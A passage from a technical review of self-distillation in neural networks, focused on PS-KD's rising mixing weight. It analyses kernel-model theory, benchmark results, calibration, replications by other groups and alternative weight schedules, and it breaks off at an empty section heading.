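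Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, study two classes whose points form overlapping clouds, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. Their student also trains only on the teacher's predictions, and they tune the penalty and the temperature in each round. Without wrong labels, one round reduced the error by less than 0.4%. With wrong labels the gains were larger, and they were nearly as large when the teacher passed on only its predicted class. In this model, the main benefit therefore comes from removing label noise, not from information about how the classes resemble each other. An experiment on photographs of cats and dogs with corrupted labels partly reproduced the pattern.

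Too many rounds made the classifier worse, and stopping after a few did nearly as well as tuning every round. The best penalties started very high and then dropped to zero. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics. Simulations agreed with the calculation, but Takanami and colleagues say it is not yet a rigorous proof.

### From a finished teacher to the previous epoch

All these weights apply to a teacher that has finished training and a student that trains to its optimum. None of the proofs shows that the weight should rise during a run, let alone linearly.

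The formulas do not carry over to a previous-epoch teacher either. In the kernel model, a long run with a constant α settles at the ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − α). If λ_best is the best penalty for a single fit, the best constant weight is therefore

α = 1 − λ/λ_best

This short calculation is not in the papers. In the example with one component, λ = 1 and λ_best = v, so the two kinds of teacher need different weights:

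| Noise variance v | Best weight, finished teacher | Best weight, previous-epoch teacher after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.80 |

The signs agree, but the weight for a previous-epoch teacher never reaches 1, because the teacher's correction builds up over many epochs. Using 1.33 in such a run would end with a share of −0.5, so the model would predict the opposite of the signal. By the same calculation, the final weight of 0.8 in PS-KD on CIFAR-100 would suit a network whose weight decay is a fifth of its best value. This assumes that the run settles, which real runs may not do. If it does settle, the final weight is the only part of the schedule that affects the result.

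The sign rule does suggest an informal argument for a rising weight. Early stopping resembles a large penalty, so further training acts like lowering it. With one component and v = 1, the best weight for a finished teacher depends on its penalty as follows:

| Penalty λ | Share of the label that the teacher keeps | Best weight α* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
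| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.9 |

As the teacher fits more of the labels, the best weight goes up. By analogy, a network should learn from the labels alone at first and rely on its own predictions only once it starts to overfit. Its weight would stay at zero or below until the epoch where ordinary training does best on new data and then rise, which differs from the schedule in PS-KD. The analogy is loose, because an undertrained model can keep training and needs no correction from a teacher.

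## Benchmark comparisons with other regularisers

The proofs concern simplified models, so evidence that PS-KD improves deep networks has to come from benchmarks, where researchers train the same network with several methods and compare the results on the same test data. These comparisons measure each method as a whole, so they cannot separate the effect of the previous-epoch teacher from that of the rising weight or of soft targets in general.

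### The original results

Kim and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged each score over three runs. They compared PS-KD with hard labels, label smoothing and two other self-distillation methods. Class-wise self-distillation (CS-KD) trains the network to make similar predictions for two images of the same class. Teacher-free distillation (TF-KD), from Yuan and colleagues, has a different teacher for each dataset. For CIFAR-100 it is an already trained network of the same design as the student, and for ImageNet it is a hand-designed distribution.

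Kim and colleagues tuned PS-KD's α_T on ResNet-18, but they mostly took settings for the other regularisers from earlier papers and used the usual 0.1 for label smoothing. This unequal tuning probably helped PS-KD most on ResNet-18.

| Test error on CIFAR-100 (%) | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Better of CS-KD and TF-KD | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.18 | 20.94 | 21.30 | 20.82 |
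| ResNet-101 | 20.75 | 19.84 | 20.10 | 19.43 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.05 | 19.80 | 19.88 | 18.73 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.65 | 17.60 | 17.33 | 17.28 |
| PyramidNet-200 | 16.80 | 17.82 | 16.48 | 15.49 |

PS-KD has the lowest error in every row, but some margins are tiny. Its lead over TF-KD on ResNeXt-29 is 0.05 points, or five of the 10,000 test images. Kim and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs. Kim, Suh and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with almost the same recipe for their paper on AI-KD, and the standard deviation was typically 0.2 to 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The 0.12-point lead over label smoothing on ResNet-18 could therefore easily be chance, and the leads of 0.32 and 0.41 points on ResNeXt-29 and ResNet-101 are uncertain. The leads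 of 1.07 points on DenseNet-121 and 2.33 points on PyramidNet are too large to be chance, but on PyramidNet label smoothing did worse than hard labels.

The gain over hard labels is also larger on ResNet-18 (3.4 points) than on the other networks (about 1.3 points each). Label smoothing gains almost as much on ResNet-18, so most of the improvement there does not require a teacher.

Kim and colleagues also tested PS-KD on ImageNet, using a 152-layer network, and on object detection and translation. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model finds and correctly names more of the objects in a photograph with fewer false alarms. They measured translation by BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases with a human translation. Higher is better for both.

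| Task | Measure | Hard labels | Label smoothing | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Error (%) | 22.19 | 21.73 | 21.41 |
| Object detection, PASCAL VOC | mAP (%) | 78.26 | 78.44 | 79.50 |
| English to German, IWSLT15 | BLEU | 28.5 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| German to English, IWSLT15 | BLEU | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| German to English, Multi30k | BLEU | 29.0 | 29.3 | 32.3 |

The supplement by Kim and colleagues repeats the ImageNet comparison with twice the batch size. The errors were 21.95% for hard labels, 21.80% for label smoothing and 21.51% for PS-KD. Doubling the batch size alone changed the hard-label error by 0.24 points, and PS-KD's gain over hard labels fell from 0.78 to 0.44 points. Kim and colleagues also used this experiment to choose α_T from five random values, probably on the same validation images used for the final scores. CS-KD and TF-KD also got five trials each,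 and all five TF-KD settings did worse than hard labels.

The detection result is indirect, because Kim and colleagues used PS-KD only to train the ImageNet network that the detector starts from. They then fine-tuned the detector for ten epochs. Scores rose for 15 of the 20 object classes. The dining-table score rose from 69.1 to 78.0, which accounts for more than a third of the average gain. With PS-KD and CutMix together, it was only 72.0, so this class seems to vary a lot between training runs.

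PS-KD's largest gain in translation was 3.3 BLEU points on Multi30k, a set of only 29,000 image captions and their translations. This fits the idea that PS-KD is a regulariser, since networks overfit more easily on small datasets.

### Combining PS-KD with other regularisers

Practitioners would rarely use PS-KD alone, so it matters whether it still helps alongside other regularisers. Kim and colleagues tested this with PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, adding Cutout, CutMix and ShakeDrop, which randomly perturbs the outputs of the network's blocks during training.

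| Error on CIFAR-100 (%) | Alone | With label smoothing | With PS-KD | Gain from PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other regulariser | 16.80 | 17.82 | 15.49 | 1.31 |
| Cutout | 16.05 | 17.15 | 14.82 | 1.23 |
| CutMix | 15.62 | 15.68 | 15.03 | 0.59 |
| CutMix and ShakeDrop | 14.07 | 14.05 | 13.59 | 0.48 |

PS-KD helped every time, but less when the other regularisers were stronger. Part of the decline may come from how the experiments split each mini-batch between PS-KD and the augmentation. On ImageNet, CutMix alone gave an error of 21.04%. Adding label smoothing lowered it to 20.77%, and adding PS-KD instead lowered it to 20.76%, a difference of about five images in 50,000.

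The gain from PS-KD also shrinks in ensembles. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of the three networks from each set of runs. For PyramidNet, this lowered the error from 16.80% to 14.58% with hard labels and from 15.49% to 14.11% with PS-KD, so the gain from PS-KD fell from 1.31 to 0.47 percentage points. They concluded that PS-KD does not make independently trained networks more alike. However, averaging removed a smaller share of the errors with PS-KD than with hard labels on all five architectures, so PS-KD may make the networks slightly more alike. With ResNet-18, the CS-KD ensemble had a lower error than the PS-KD one (18.39% against 18.79%).

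### Calibration

The results for calibration are less consistent than those for accuracy.

| Calibration error on CIFAR-100 (%) | Hard labels | Label smoothing | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.84 | 10.79 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.02 | 3.43 | 6.92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.34 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.17 | 22.14 | 9.15 |
| PyramidNet-200 | 8.04 | 3.46 | 1.83 |

PS-KD lowered calibration error on four networks but more than doubled it on ResNeXt-29. That network was already the best calibrated when trained with hard labels, so softer targets probably made it underconfident. With α_T = 0.7, its calibration error was 6.3%, still higher than with hard labels.

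PS-KD's advantage is clearer in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which measures whether a network is less confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers. The curve tracks a classifier's error rate as it answers more images, starting with those it is most confident about, and a smaller area is better. On PyramidNet, the AURC (times 1,000) was 37 with hard labels, 105 with label smoothing and 32 with PS-KD. Label smoothing improved this network's calibration error but made its confidence a much worse guide to which answers were wrong. PS-KD had the lowest AURC and the lowest negative log-likelihood on all five networks.

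Kim, Suh and colleagues confirmed PS-KD's good calibration on CIFAR-100 but not on five other datasets. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-18 had a calibration error of 11.9% with hard labels and 1.4% with PS-KD. They also trained three networks on each of the other datasets: Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and four fine-grained sets of birds, dogs, indoor scenes and aircraft, whose classes look alike. PS-KD made calibration worse in all 15 cases, with errors of 14% to 34%, compared with 2% to 13% for hard labels.

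The likely cause is the mixing weight. Kim, Suh and colleagues kept the published settings of the methods they compared, so α_T was presumably 0.8. When Kim and colleagues searched over α_T on ImageNet, the calibration error was 13.7% at α_T = 0.8 and 1.9% at 0.3. A value that suits CIFAR-100 can therefore make a network far too underconfident on other data.

Temperature scaling can correct this with little computation by dividing all logits of a finished network by one number, fitted on held-out data. AI-KD's six calibration errors with ResNet-18 ranged from 14% to 26%, and temperature scaling brought them all below 5%. It would probably work for PS-KD too. But it also works for networks trained on hard labels, so it can provide some of PS-KD's advantage in calibration error without distillation. Kim and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

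### Tests by other groups

Researchers who introduce new self-distillation methods often use PS-KD as a baseline. They have no reason to favour it, but also little reason to tune it well.

Liang, Li and colleagues ran PS-KD with five random seeds in *Efficient One Pass Self-distillation with Zipf's Label Smoothing* (2022). Their own method needs no teacher. It ranks the wrong classes for each image and gives each one a target proportional to 1/rank. *SDPGO* (Su, Yun and Zheng, NeurIPS 2025) takes its teacher from the previous mini-batch and adjusts the teacher's weight using gradients. *Teacher-Guided Student Self-Knowledge Distillation Using Diffusion Model* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists PS-KD among eight self-distillation methods on ImageNet. The table converts all accuracies to errors.

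| Network and dataset | Reported by | Hard labels (%) | PS-KD (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Kim and colleagues | 24.18 | 20.82 | 3.36 |
| | Kim, Suh and colleagues | 23.97 | 21.16 | 2.81 |
| | Liang and colleagues | 24.49 | 23.26 | 1.23 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | Kim and colleagues | 20.05 | 18.73 | 1.32 |
| | Kim, Suh and colleagues | 19.71 | 18.69 | 1.02 |
| | Liang and colleagues | 22.14 | 21.18 | 0.96 |
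| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Kim and colleagues | 22.19 | 21.41 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Liang and colleagues | 23.52 | 23.34 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Su and colleagues | 30.25 | 28.41 | 1.84 |
| | Wang and colleagues | 30.24 | 29.04 | 1.20 |

Every group found a gain, but on CIFAR-100 the other groups' gains were all smaller than the original gains. The closest replication, by Kim, Suh and colleagues, used the same number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and weight decay as the original and came near its results. Liang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 300, with a fifth of the weight decay, and found about a third of the original gain on ResNet-18. If PS-KD mainly acted as extra weight decay, as the kernel model suggests, it should help more when weight decay is weaker. But the recipes differ in other ways too, so the smaller gain is only weak evidence against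 that account.

The two results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet are harder to interpret. Their baselines are almost identical, which suggests that both groups took them from the same standard reference network. If so, the gains also include the effect of any difference in training recipe. The two papers' results for last-mini-batch distillation also differ by 0.8 points. Su and colleagues compared seven small networks on CIFAR-100, where PS-KD improved accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points, averaging 1.2.

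Some results that look like replications of PS-KD are copied from the original paper. Dahri and colleagues give PS-KD accuracies of 79.18% for ResNet-18 and 80.57% for ResNet-101, exactly 100 minus the errors in that paper. Only their result for MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, comes from elsewhere. It shows a gain of 1.5 points, close to the 1.7 that Su and colleagues found for a network of the same name. Dahri and colleagues claim an average lead of about 4.5 points over PS-KD, but the three comparisons in their table average 3.2.

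Kim, Suh and colleagues ran the broadest test, with three networks on six datasets. PS-KD lowered the error in 15 of the 18 cases. The three exceptions were all ResNet-50 on fine-grained datasets, where the error rose from 37.5% to 39.4% on birds, from 38.8% to 39.7% on indoor scenes, and from 17.9% to 19.4% on aircraft. Standard deviations were as high as 1.9 points over three runs, so none of these increases is certain, but there is no sign of a gain either. The study has no label-smoothing baseline, so its results don't show whether the teacher adds any benefit beyond uniform smoothing.

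The ranking of rival methods also depends on which group runs the experiments. Liang and colleagues reported that their own method beat PS-KD by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, but PS-KD was ahead by 1.0 when Kim, Suh and colleagues ran both. CS-KD did worse than PS-KD on all five networks in the original paper, but beat it by 1.3 points on ResNet-18 in the experiments of Liang and colleagues. A difference of about a point between self-distillation methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better in general.

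### Finished teachers from earlier runs

Born-again networks are a natural comparison because their teacher, unlike a previous-epoch teacher, has finished training. Furlanello and colleagues tested four sizes of DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Students trained only on the teacher's predictions had error rates 0.8 to 1.3 points lower than their teachers'. Keeping the label in the loss reduced the gain to between 0.5 and 0.8 points. But for the two language models they tested, the method worked only with the label included. They suggested this was because the image teachers had fitted their training data perfectly and the language teachers had not.

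On CIFAR-10, where errors were already below 7%, the students did better in five cases and slightly worse in three. Training further generations on CIFAR-100 gave uneven gains that levelled off after a few rounds, though the best single network in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, with an error of 15.5%, came from the third generation. *Knowledge Distillation in Generations* (2018) also found that accuracy often levels off after a few generations, and attributes this to teachers' predictions becoming almost as sharp as hard labels. Teachers trained to spread more probability over the wrong classes produced better students than ordinary born-again teachers.

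Liang and colleagues compared a single born-again generation with PS-KD under one recipe. The table gives the gain in accuracy over hard labels, in points:

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 1.80 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Born-again, one generation | 1.45 | 0.53 | 2.24 | −0.97 |
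| PS-KD | 1.23 | 0.96 | 1.81 | 1.33 |

The finished teacher was slightly better with ResNet-18, and the previous-epoch teacher was better with DenseNet-121. PS-KD was never the worst by a wide margin, but it did worse than plain label smoothing in the first column. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, born-again training gained 0.05 points, PS-KD 0.18 and label smoothing 0.19.

PS-KD takes less compute than born-again training, which needs at least two complete runs. Liang and colleagues found that PS-KD took 2.18 hours per ImageNet epoch, 20% more than the 1.82 hours for ordinary training, and used 44% more GPU memory. Label smoothing added almost no overhead.

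Kim, Suh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and got an error of 21.3% with only the previous-epoch teacher, 22.2% with only the finished one and 20.3% with both. The comparison probably favours the previous-epoch teacher, which has three times the weight of the finished one in their full method. Still, the lower error with both suggests that the two teachers help in partly different ways.

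### Newer and larger vision models

All these image benchmarks are modest in size, and the PS-KD scores above come from convolutional networks, whereas many current vision models are transformers. There seems to be no published test of PS-KD on a large vision transformer. Wang and colleagues trained a small one, Swin-Tiny, on ImageNet, but did not include PS-KD in that comparison.

A related method is nevertheless standard in this field. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes how modern vision transformers learn from unlabelled images. As in Mean Teacher, the teacher is a running average of the student's weights, and the student learns to match the teacher's output on a different crop of the same image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) likewise describes DINO, a well-known method of this kind, as self-distillation with a teacher built from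 the student's earlier versions. These methods use no labels, so they have no mixing weight between label and teacher, and their success is not evidence for the PS-KD schedule.

Training recipes for vision transformers also tend to include label smoothing, CutMix and several other regularisers from the start. PS-KD's gain on PyramidNet fell by more than half when CutMix was added, so a transformer trained this way would probably gain less from PS-KD than the CIFAR-100 results suggest.

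## Experiments on the size and schedule of the mixing weight

To measure the effect of the mixing weight, researchers have to keep the network, data and training recipe the same and change only the mixing weight. They can vary its final value α_T or how it changes over training to reach that value.

### How large the weight should become

On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer network three times at each of several values of α_T from 0 to 1. Calibration was best at 0.8, and they chose that value. The error kept falling above 0.8, but the network became underconfident.

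The confidence histograms show how strong this effect is. With hard labels, 68% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 51% at α_T = 0.8 and 27% at α_T = 1. Using the middle of each bin, average confidence was roughly 0.84, 0.76 and 0.64, while accuracy rose only from about 75% to about 78%. The network was thus overconfident with hard labels and strongly underconfident at α_T = 1. Each histogram contains 10,000 images, the size of the test set, whereas a tenth of the training images would be only 5,000, so at least this part of the analysis seems to use test images.

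On ImageNet they drew five values of α_T at random and trained a 152-layer network with each:

| α_T | Error (%) | NLL | Calibration error (%) | AURC (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 21.95 | 0.89 | 5.1 | 61.6 |
| 0.1 | 21.89 | 0.86 | 3.0 | 60.9 |
| 0.3 | 21.51 | 0.84 | 1.9 | 60.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.67 | 0.88 | 7.3 | 63.2 |
| 0.8 | 22.40 | 1.00 | 13.7 | 68.0 |
| 0.9 | 22.69 | 1.06 | 17.1 | 69.8 |

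The mixing weight that worked well on CIFAR-100 made the ImageNet network worse than training with hard labels on every measure. The best weight for ImageNet is probably between 0.1 and 0.5, but these results are too close to narrow it further, because the errors at 0.3 and 0.5 differ by 80 images out of 50,000 and apparently come from one run each.

Kim and colleagues describe PS-KD as fairly robust to α_T. Their evidence on CIFAR-100 is that with α_T = 0.8, which they tuned on one network, PS-KD also had the lowest error of the methods compared on the other four. This shows that PS-KD can outperform the other methods without retuning α_T for each network, but not that α_T has little effect on the error. They report a second value for only one of those four networks, ResNeXt-29, where the error was 17.06% with α_T = 0.7 and 17.28% with 0.8, a difference that could be chance.

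Across five random settings on ImageNet, the error varied by 1.2 points with PS-KD and 1.6 points with CS-KD. This is a modest difference, although PS-KD has been described as much more robust. The variation with PS-KD is also nearly three times its best gain over hard labels of 0.44 points. The claim of robustness does hold for mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.5, all of which did at least slightly better than hard labels.

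### Why the best weight was smaller on ImageNet

One possible reason for a lower α_T on ImageNet is that the previous epoch's teacher is out of date there. Kim and colleagues raised this concern only to explain why a fresher teacher might increase the gain, and they did not report a run with a teacher from epoch t − 0.5.

Their two ImageNet experiments are weak evidence against the idea. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates per epoch, so staleness should do less harm, but the gain over hard labels was smaller with the larger batches. The results of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues point the other way, since updating their teacher less often lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but that teacher started from a pretrained model.

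Another possible reason is how closely the network fits its training data. Late in training on CIFAR-100, a network usually gives the true class a probability close to 1 for almost every training image, so even α = 0.8 leaves a nearly hard target. ImageNet networks usually fit their training images less closely. If the teacher gives the true class 0.75 on average, α = 0.8 lowers that class's target by 0.2, about twice as much as label smoothing at 0.1. The student then becomes less confident, and it serves as the teacher in the next epoch. The high calibration errors at α = 0.8 and 0.9 are consistent with this explanation, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

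The length of training may matter too. Kim and colleagues trained for far fewer epochs on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, so their results can't separate the effect of training length from that of dataset size.

### A rising weight against a constant one

Kim and colleagues compared constant mixing weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with linear growth to 0.8, using DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. Larger constant weights did better, and even 0.1 gave a lower error and NLL than label smoothing of the same strength. Linear growth had the lowest error and NLL of all.

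Linear growth to 0.8 beat a constant weight of 0.8, but it averages only 0.4 over the run, so the two schedules differ in both the timing and the total amount of distillation. Linear growth also beat a constant 0.4, which has the same average. Neither the average nor the final value alone can therefore explain the result.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge because Kim and colleagues published curves without numbers. In their main results, PS-KD beat label smoothing on this network by about one point. The results for all the constant weights fall between those two, so linear growth beat the constant 0.8 by at most about one point, and probably less. In a looser comparison, Kim, Suh and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 did about equally well with PS-KD and with a previous-epoch teacher at a constant weight, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

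Surprisingly, a constant weight of 0.8 beat every smaller constant weight, even though in the first epochs four fifths of the target comes from a network that has learned almost nothing. A poor early teacher therefore seems to do little lasting harm on CIFAR-100, which weakens the argument that the weight has to start low because early predictions are unreliable.

The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset. Kim and colleagues did not test stepwise or exponential growth, or schedules in which the weight stops rising early or falls. They also did not test constant weights above 0.8, although the error was still improving as the weight approached 0.8.

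*VISTA* fills part of the gap with a different teacher, a weighted average of predictions from many past epochs. An epoch counts for more if its network classified validation images correctly that more accurate epochs got wrong. With E epochs in total, the teacher's share after epoch t is

α_t = (1 − e^(−2u)) / (1 − e^(−2)), with u = (t − 1)/(E − 1)

The teacher's weight rises quickly, then levels off, and reaches 1 at the end of training, when the target no longer includes the label. In an ablation (an experiment that changes one component of a method), linear, cosine and exponential growth gave nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the exact shape of the rise matters little. Constant weights of 0 and 1 did much worse, but the first removes the teacher and the second removes the labels, so the ablation doesn't show that a rising weight beats a moderate constant one.

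### Ramps in semi-supervised learning

Rising weights were common in semi-supervised learning before PS-KD. Laine and Aila multiplied their penalty on changing predictions by

w(t) = w_max · exp(−5(1 − r)²)

where r rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80 of 300 epochs, and then kept it constant. (They also scaled w_max by the labelled share of the data.) They report that a slow ramp was very important, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify the data in any meaningful way. A network that gives the same output for every image, for example, satisfies the penalty perfectly. They published no comparison of ramps, so this is an observation from practice.

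Other methods use simpler curves. *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training* (2020) sets the weight to λ · e^(5(t/T − 1)) over a ramp of T steps, for example the first tenth of training. *SoftMatch* (2023) describes a linear ramp, λ_max · min(t/T, 1), as a common way to limit the influence of wrong guesses for unlabelled examples early in training.

This reason applies less to PS-KD, where every example has a label and the label makes up at least a fifth of the target. It also can't explain the ramp in *DuoLM* (2026), a recommendation system that increases its distillation weight linearly over a chosen fraction of the updates and then keeps it constant. DuoLM's teacher scores are cached and don't change during training, so the teacher is as reliable at the start as at the end.

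The table compares some of these schedules by the share of the maximum weight that they reach at different points of a run. The row for *ProSelfLC*, a method for training on wrong labels, contains only the part of its weight that depends on time:

| Schedule | 10% of the run | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, linear | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| *VISTA* | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1 |
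| Laine and Aila | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *ProSelfLC* (2022), with B = 16 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 |

### Weights that depend on the model's confidence

A schedule based on time alone gives every example the same weight in a given epoch. *ProSelfLC* multiplies a time factor by a confidence factor:

α(t, p) = g(t) · l(p)

g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−B(t/T − 0.5)))

Here T is the total number of training steps, and B sets how abruptly the weight rises around the middle of the run. The confidence factor l(p) is the entropy-based weight that Lee and colleagues used on its own. A prediction with a confidence factor of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.09 early in training, when g(t) = 0.1, and 0.81 late in training, when g(t) = 0.9, at which point it can outweigh the label.

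*ProSelfLC* uses the current network's prediction rather than the previous epoch's, and sharpens it with a temperature below 1. It compares weighting schemes on CIFAR-100 with randomly corrupted labels, using the same sharpening in every case. A weight based on the time factor alone beat a constant weight on three of four measures, but the network fitted the correctly labelled training images much less well. Adding the confidence factor gave a better balance. The differences were fairly small because the sharpening had already improved all the variants.

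Larger gains appear in the main results, where each method has its own tuned settings:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | Hard labels | Constant weight | *ProSelfLC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 74.5 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| 40% random labels | 47.6 | 61.1 | 68.4 |

The constant weights in the search went no higher than 0.5, whereas the *ProSelfLC* weight can come close to 1 late in training, so some of its advantage may come from the larger weight rather than from its increase during training. On clean labels, the setting in which Kim and colleagues tested PS-KD, the gain over a constant weight was about one point.

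In *Dynamic Self-Distillation via Previous Mini-batches for Fine-tuning Small Language Models*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2024) also make the weight depend on confidence. Their teacher is the model from one training step earlier. They keep the label term at weight 1 and multiply the teacher's term by (1 − u/U) · w, where u is the entropy of the prediction and dividing by U scales it to between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the teacher's share of the target is therefore at most w/(1 + w), or one half for w = 1.

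This version beat a constant weight in every comparison across six small language models and seven text classification tasks, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. But the experiment doesn't isolate the weight, because the method also adjusts the temperature for each example. The temperature is described in the paper's text as rising when the model does badly on an example, but the formula lowers it. A separate grid of 30 runs on two tasks tested constant values of w. Fu and colleagues concluded that w = 1 was enough and that values near 2 made training rely too much on the model's own predictions.

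### Schedules that lower the teacher's share

If a teacher is already good when training starts, there is a case for the opposite schedule, in which the student follows the teacher first and the labels later. *Speech to Text Adaptation* (2020) trains a model to recognise a speaker's intent, with a separate pretrained model as the teacher, and gives three schedules for the teacher's weight at epoch t:

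- the error rate on the current batch, which falls as the student improves;
- exp(1 − t), which is 1 in the first epoch, 0.37 in the second and 0.14 in the third;
- 0.1 · max(0, 1 − |t − μ|/(0.5μ)), a triangle that starts at epoch μ/2, peaks at epoch μ and returns to zero at epoch 1.5μ.

The first rule is the reverse of the one in Dong and colleagues' experiments, where the teacher's share grows with the batch accuracy. Each rule suits its type of teacher, because a pretrained teacher helps most while the student is weak, whereas a network's own predictions are of little use as targets until it has learned something.

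*β-OPSD* (2026) directly compares rising and falling weights. Its student is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that learns to solve mathematics problems. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that also receives the correct solution. The target combines the teacher's logits, with weight w, and the current student's logits, with weight 1 − w, so w divides the target between teacher and student rather than between teacher and label.

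Each run lasts 200 steps, but the reported scores seem to come from the model at step 100, so the table also gives the average weight up to that point. The published percentages, from 12 attempts at each of 90 competition problems, convert to these counts:

| Teacher's weight over 200 steps | Average over the first 100 steps | Correct answers out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.50 | 380 |
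| 0.2 rising to 0.8 | 0.35 | 379 |
| 0.8 falling to 0.2 | 0.65 | 381 |
| 0.5 rising to 0.8 | 0.57 | 397 |
| 0.8 falling to 0.5 | 0.73 | 393 |

Reversing the schedule's direction changed the count by two answers in one pair and four in the other. The gap between the best and worst schedules is 18 answers, or 1.7 points, which could also be chance. This controlled test provides no evidence that a rising weight is better than a falling one, but we can infer little about PS-KD from it because the teacher here is strong from the first step.

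### Choosing a weight in practice

For a new dataset, tuning the final weight, α_T, is more important than tuning the shape of the schedule. The wrong α_T worsened ImageNet results by more than a point, whereas the rising curves in the *VISTA* ablation gave almost the same results. Linear growth is a reasonable default because it has only one setting and did best in the one direct test with a previous-epoch teacher.

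The values 0.3 and 0.8 are good first choices for α_T. A value of 0.8 is more promising for a small dataset and a long run in which the network fits nearly all its training examples, while 0.3 is safer for a large dataset or a short run. If average confidence on held-out data is well below accuracy after a trial, as it was on ImageNet at 0.8, α_T is probably too high.

The choice of mixing weight also depends on how the classifier will be used. If only the predicted class matters, or if temperature scaling will correct the probabilities afterwards, error rate is the right criterion, and on data like CIFAR-100 it can favour weights above 0.8. If the probabilities will be used uncorrected, NLL is a better guide because it penalises both wrong classes and miscalibrated confidence.

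With a large dataset, updating the teacher several times an epoch is worth one trial run, ideally with α_T retuned. Weights that depend on confidence are a lower priority when the labels are clean, because they bring small gains and add settings to tune.

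## Experiments on the quality of the teacher and of the labels

Kim and colleagues' good results with a large constant weight suggest that a teacher can be quite poor and still help. Researchers have tested this by giving the same student weaker or less-trained teachers, and by corrupting the labels.

### Teachers with very little training

Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch and a ResNet-50 for 50 epochs of a 200-epoch schedule, then distilled each into two small networks on CIFAR-100. The table compares these teachers with fully trained ones. It gives test accuracies in percent, with student accuracies averaged over three runs.

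| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.38 | 70.34 |
| ResNet-18, one epoch | 15.48 | 70.65 | 71.82 |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 75.87 | 71.05 | 72.05 |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 45.82 | 71.45 | 72.11 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 78.16 | 71.04 | 72.15 |

The one-epoch teacher misclassifies about 85% of test images, yet it produced most of the gain that a fully trained ResNet-18 did. The ResNet-50 stopped at 50 epochs was as useful a teacher as the fully trained one. Yuan and colleagues also saved nine checkpoints from ordinary training runs of ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-29, and MobileNetV2 improved with every one of them as its teacher. The effect was less even on Tiny ImageNet, where a teacher with 9.4% accuracy added 1.2 points to MobileNetV2's accuracy but only 0.15 to ShuffleNetV2's.

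They also used a weaker network as the teacher for a stronger one. Using MobileNetV2 as the teacher raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.3%, although MobileNetV2 was 7.5 points less accurate than the ResNet-18 baseline.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the teacher acts as learned label smoothing, because a network with 15% accuracy can't provide reliable information about which classes resemble each other, so the gain must come largely from softer targets. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. It doesn't include a student trained with ordinary label smoothing, and 15% is still fifteen times chance on 100 classes, so even this teacher's predictions may separate animals from vehicles. They also chose the hyperparameters by grid search. If the search gave the weak teachers a high temperature, their targets would have been nearly uniform whatever they had learned.

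This further suggests that α need not start low in PS-KD, since a bad teacher did no harm here as long as the labels stayed in the loss. But it does not show that the earliest PS-KD teachers contribute much, because PS-KD replaces each teacher after one epoch, whereas the weak teacher in this experiment was used for the whole run.

### Accurate teachers with poor students

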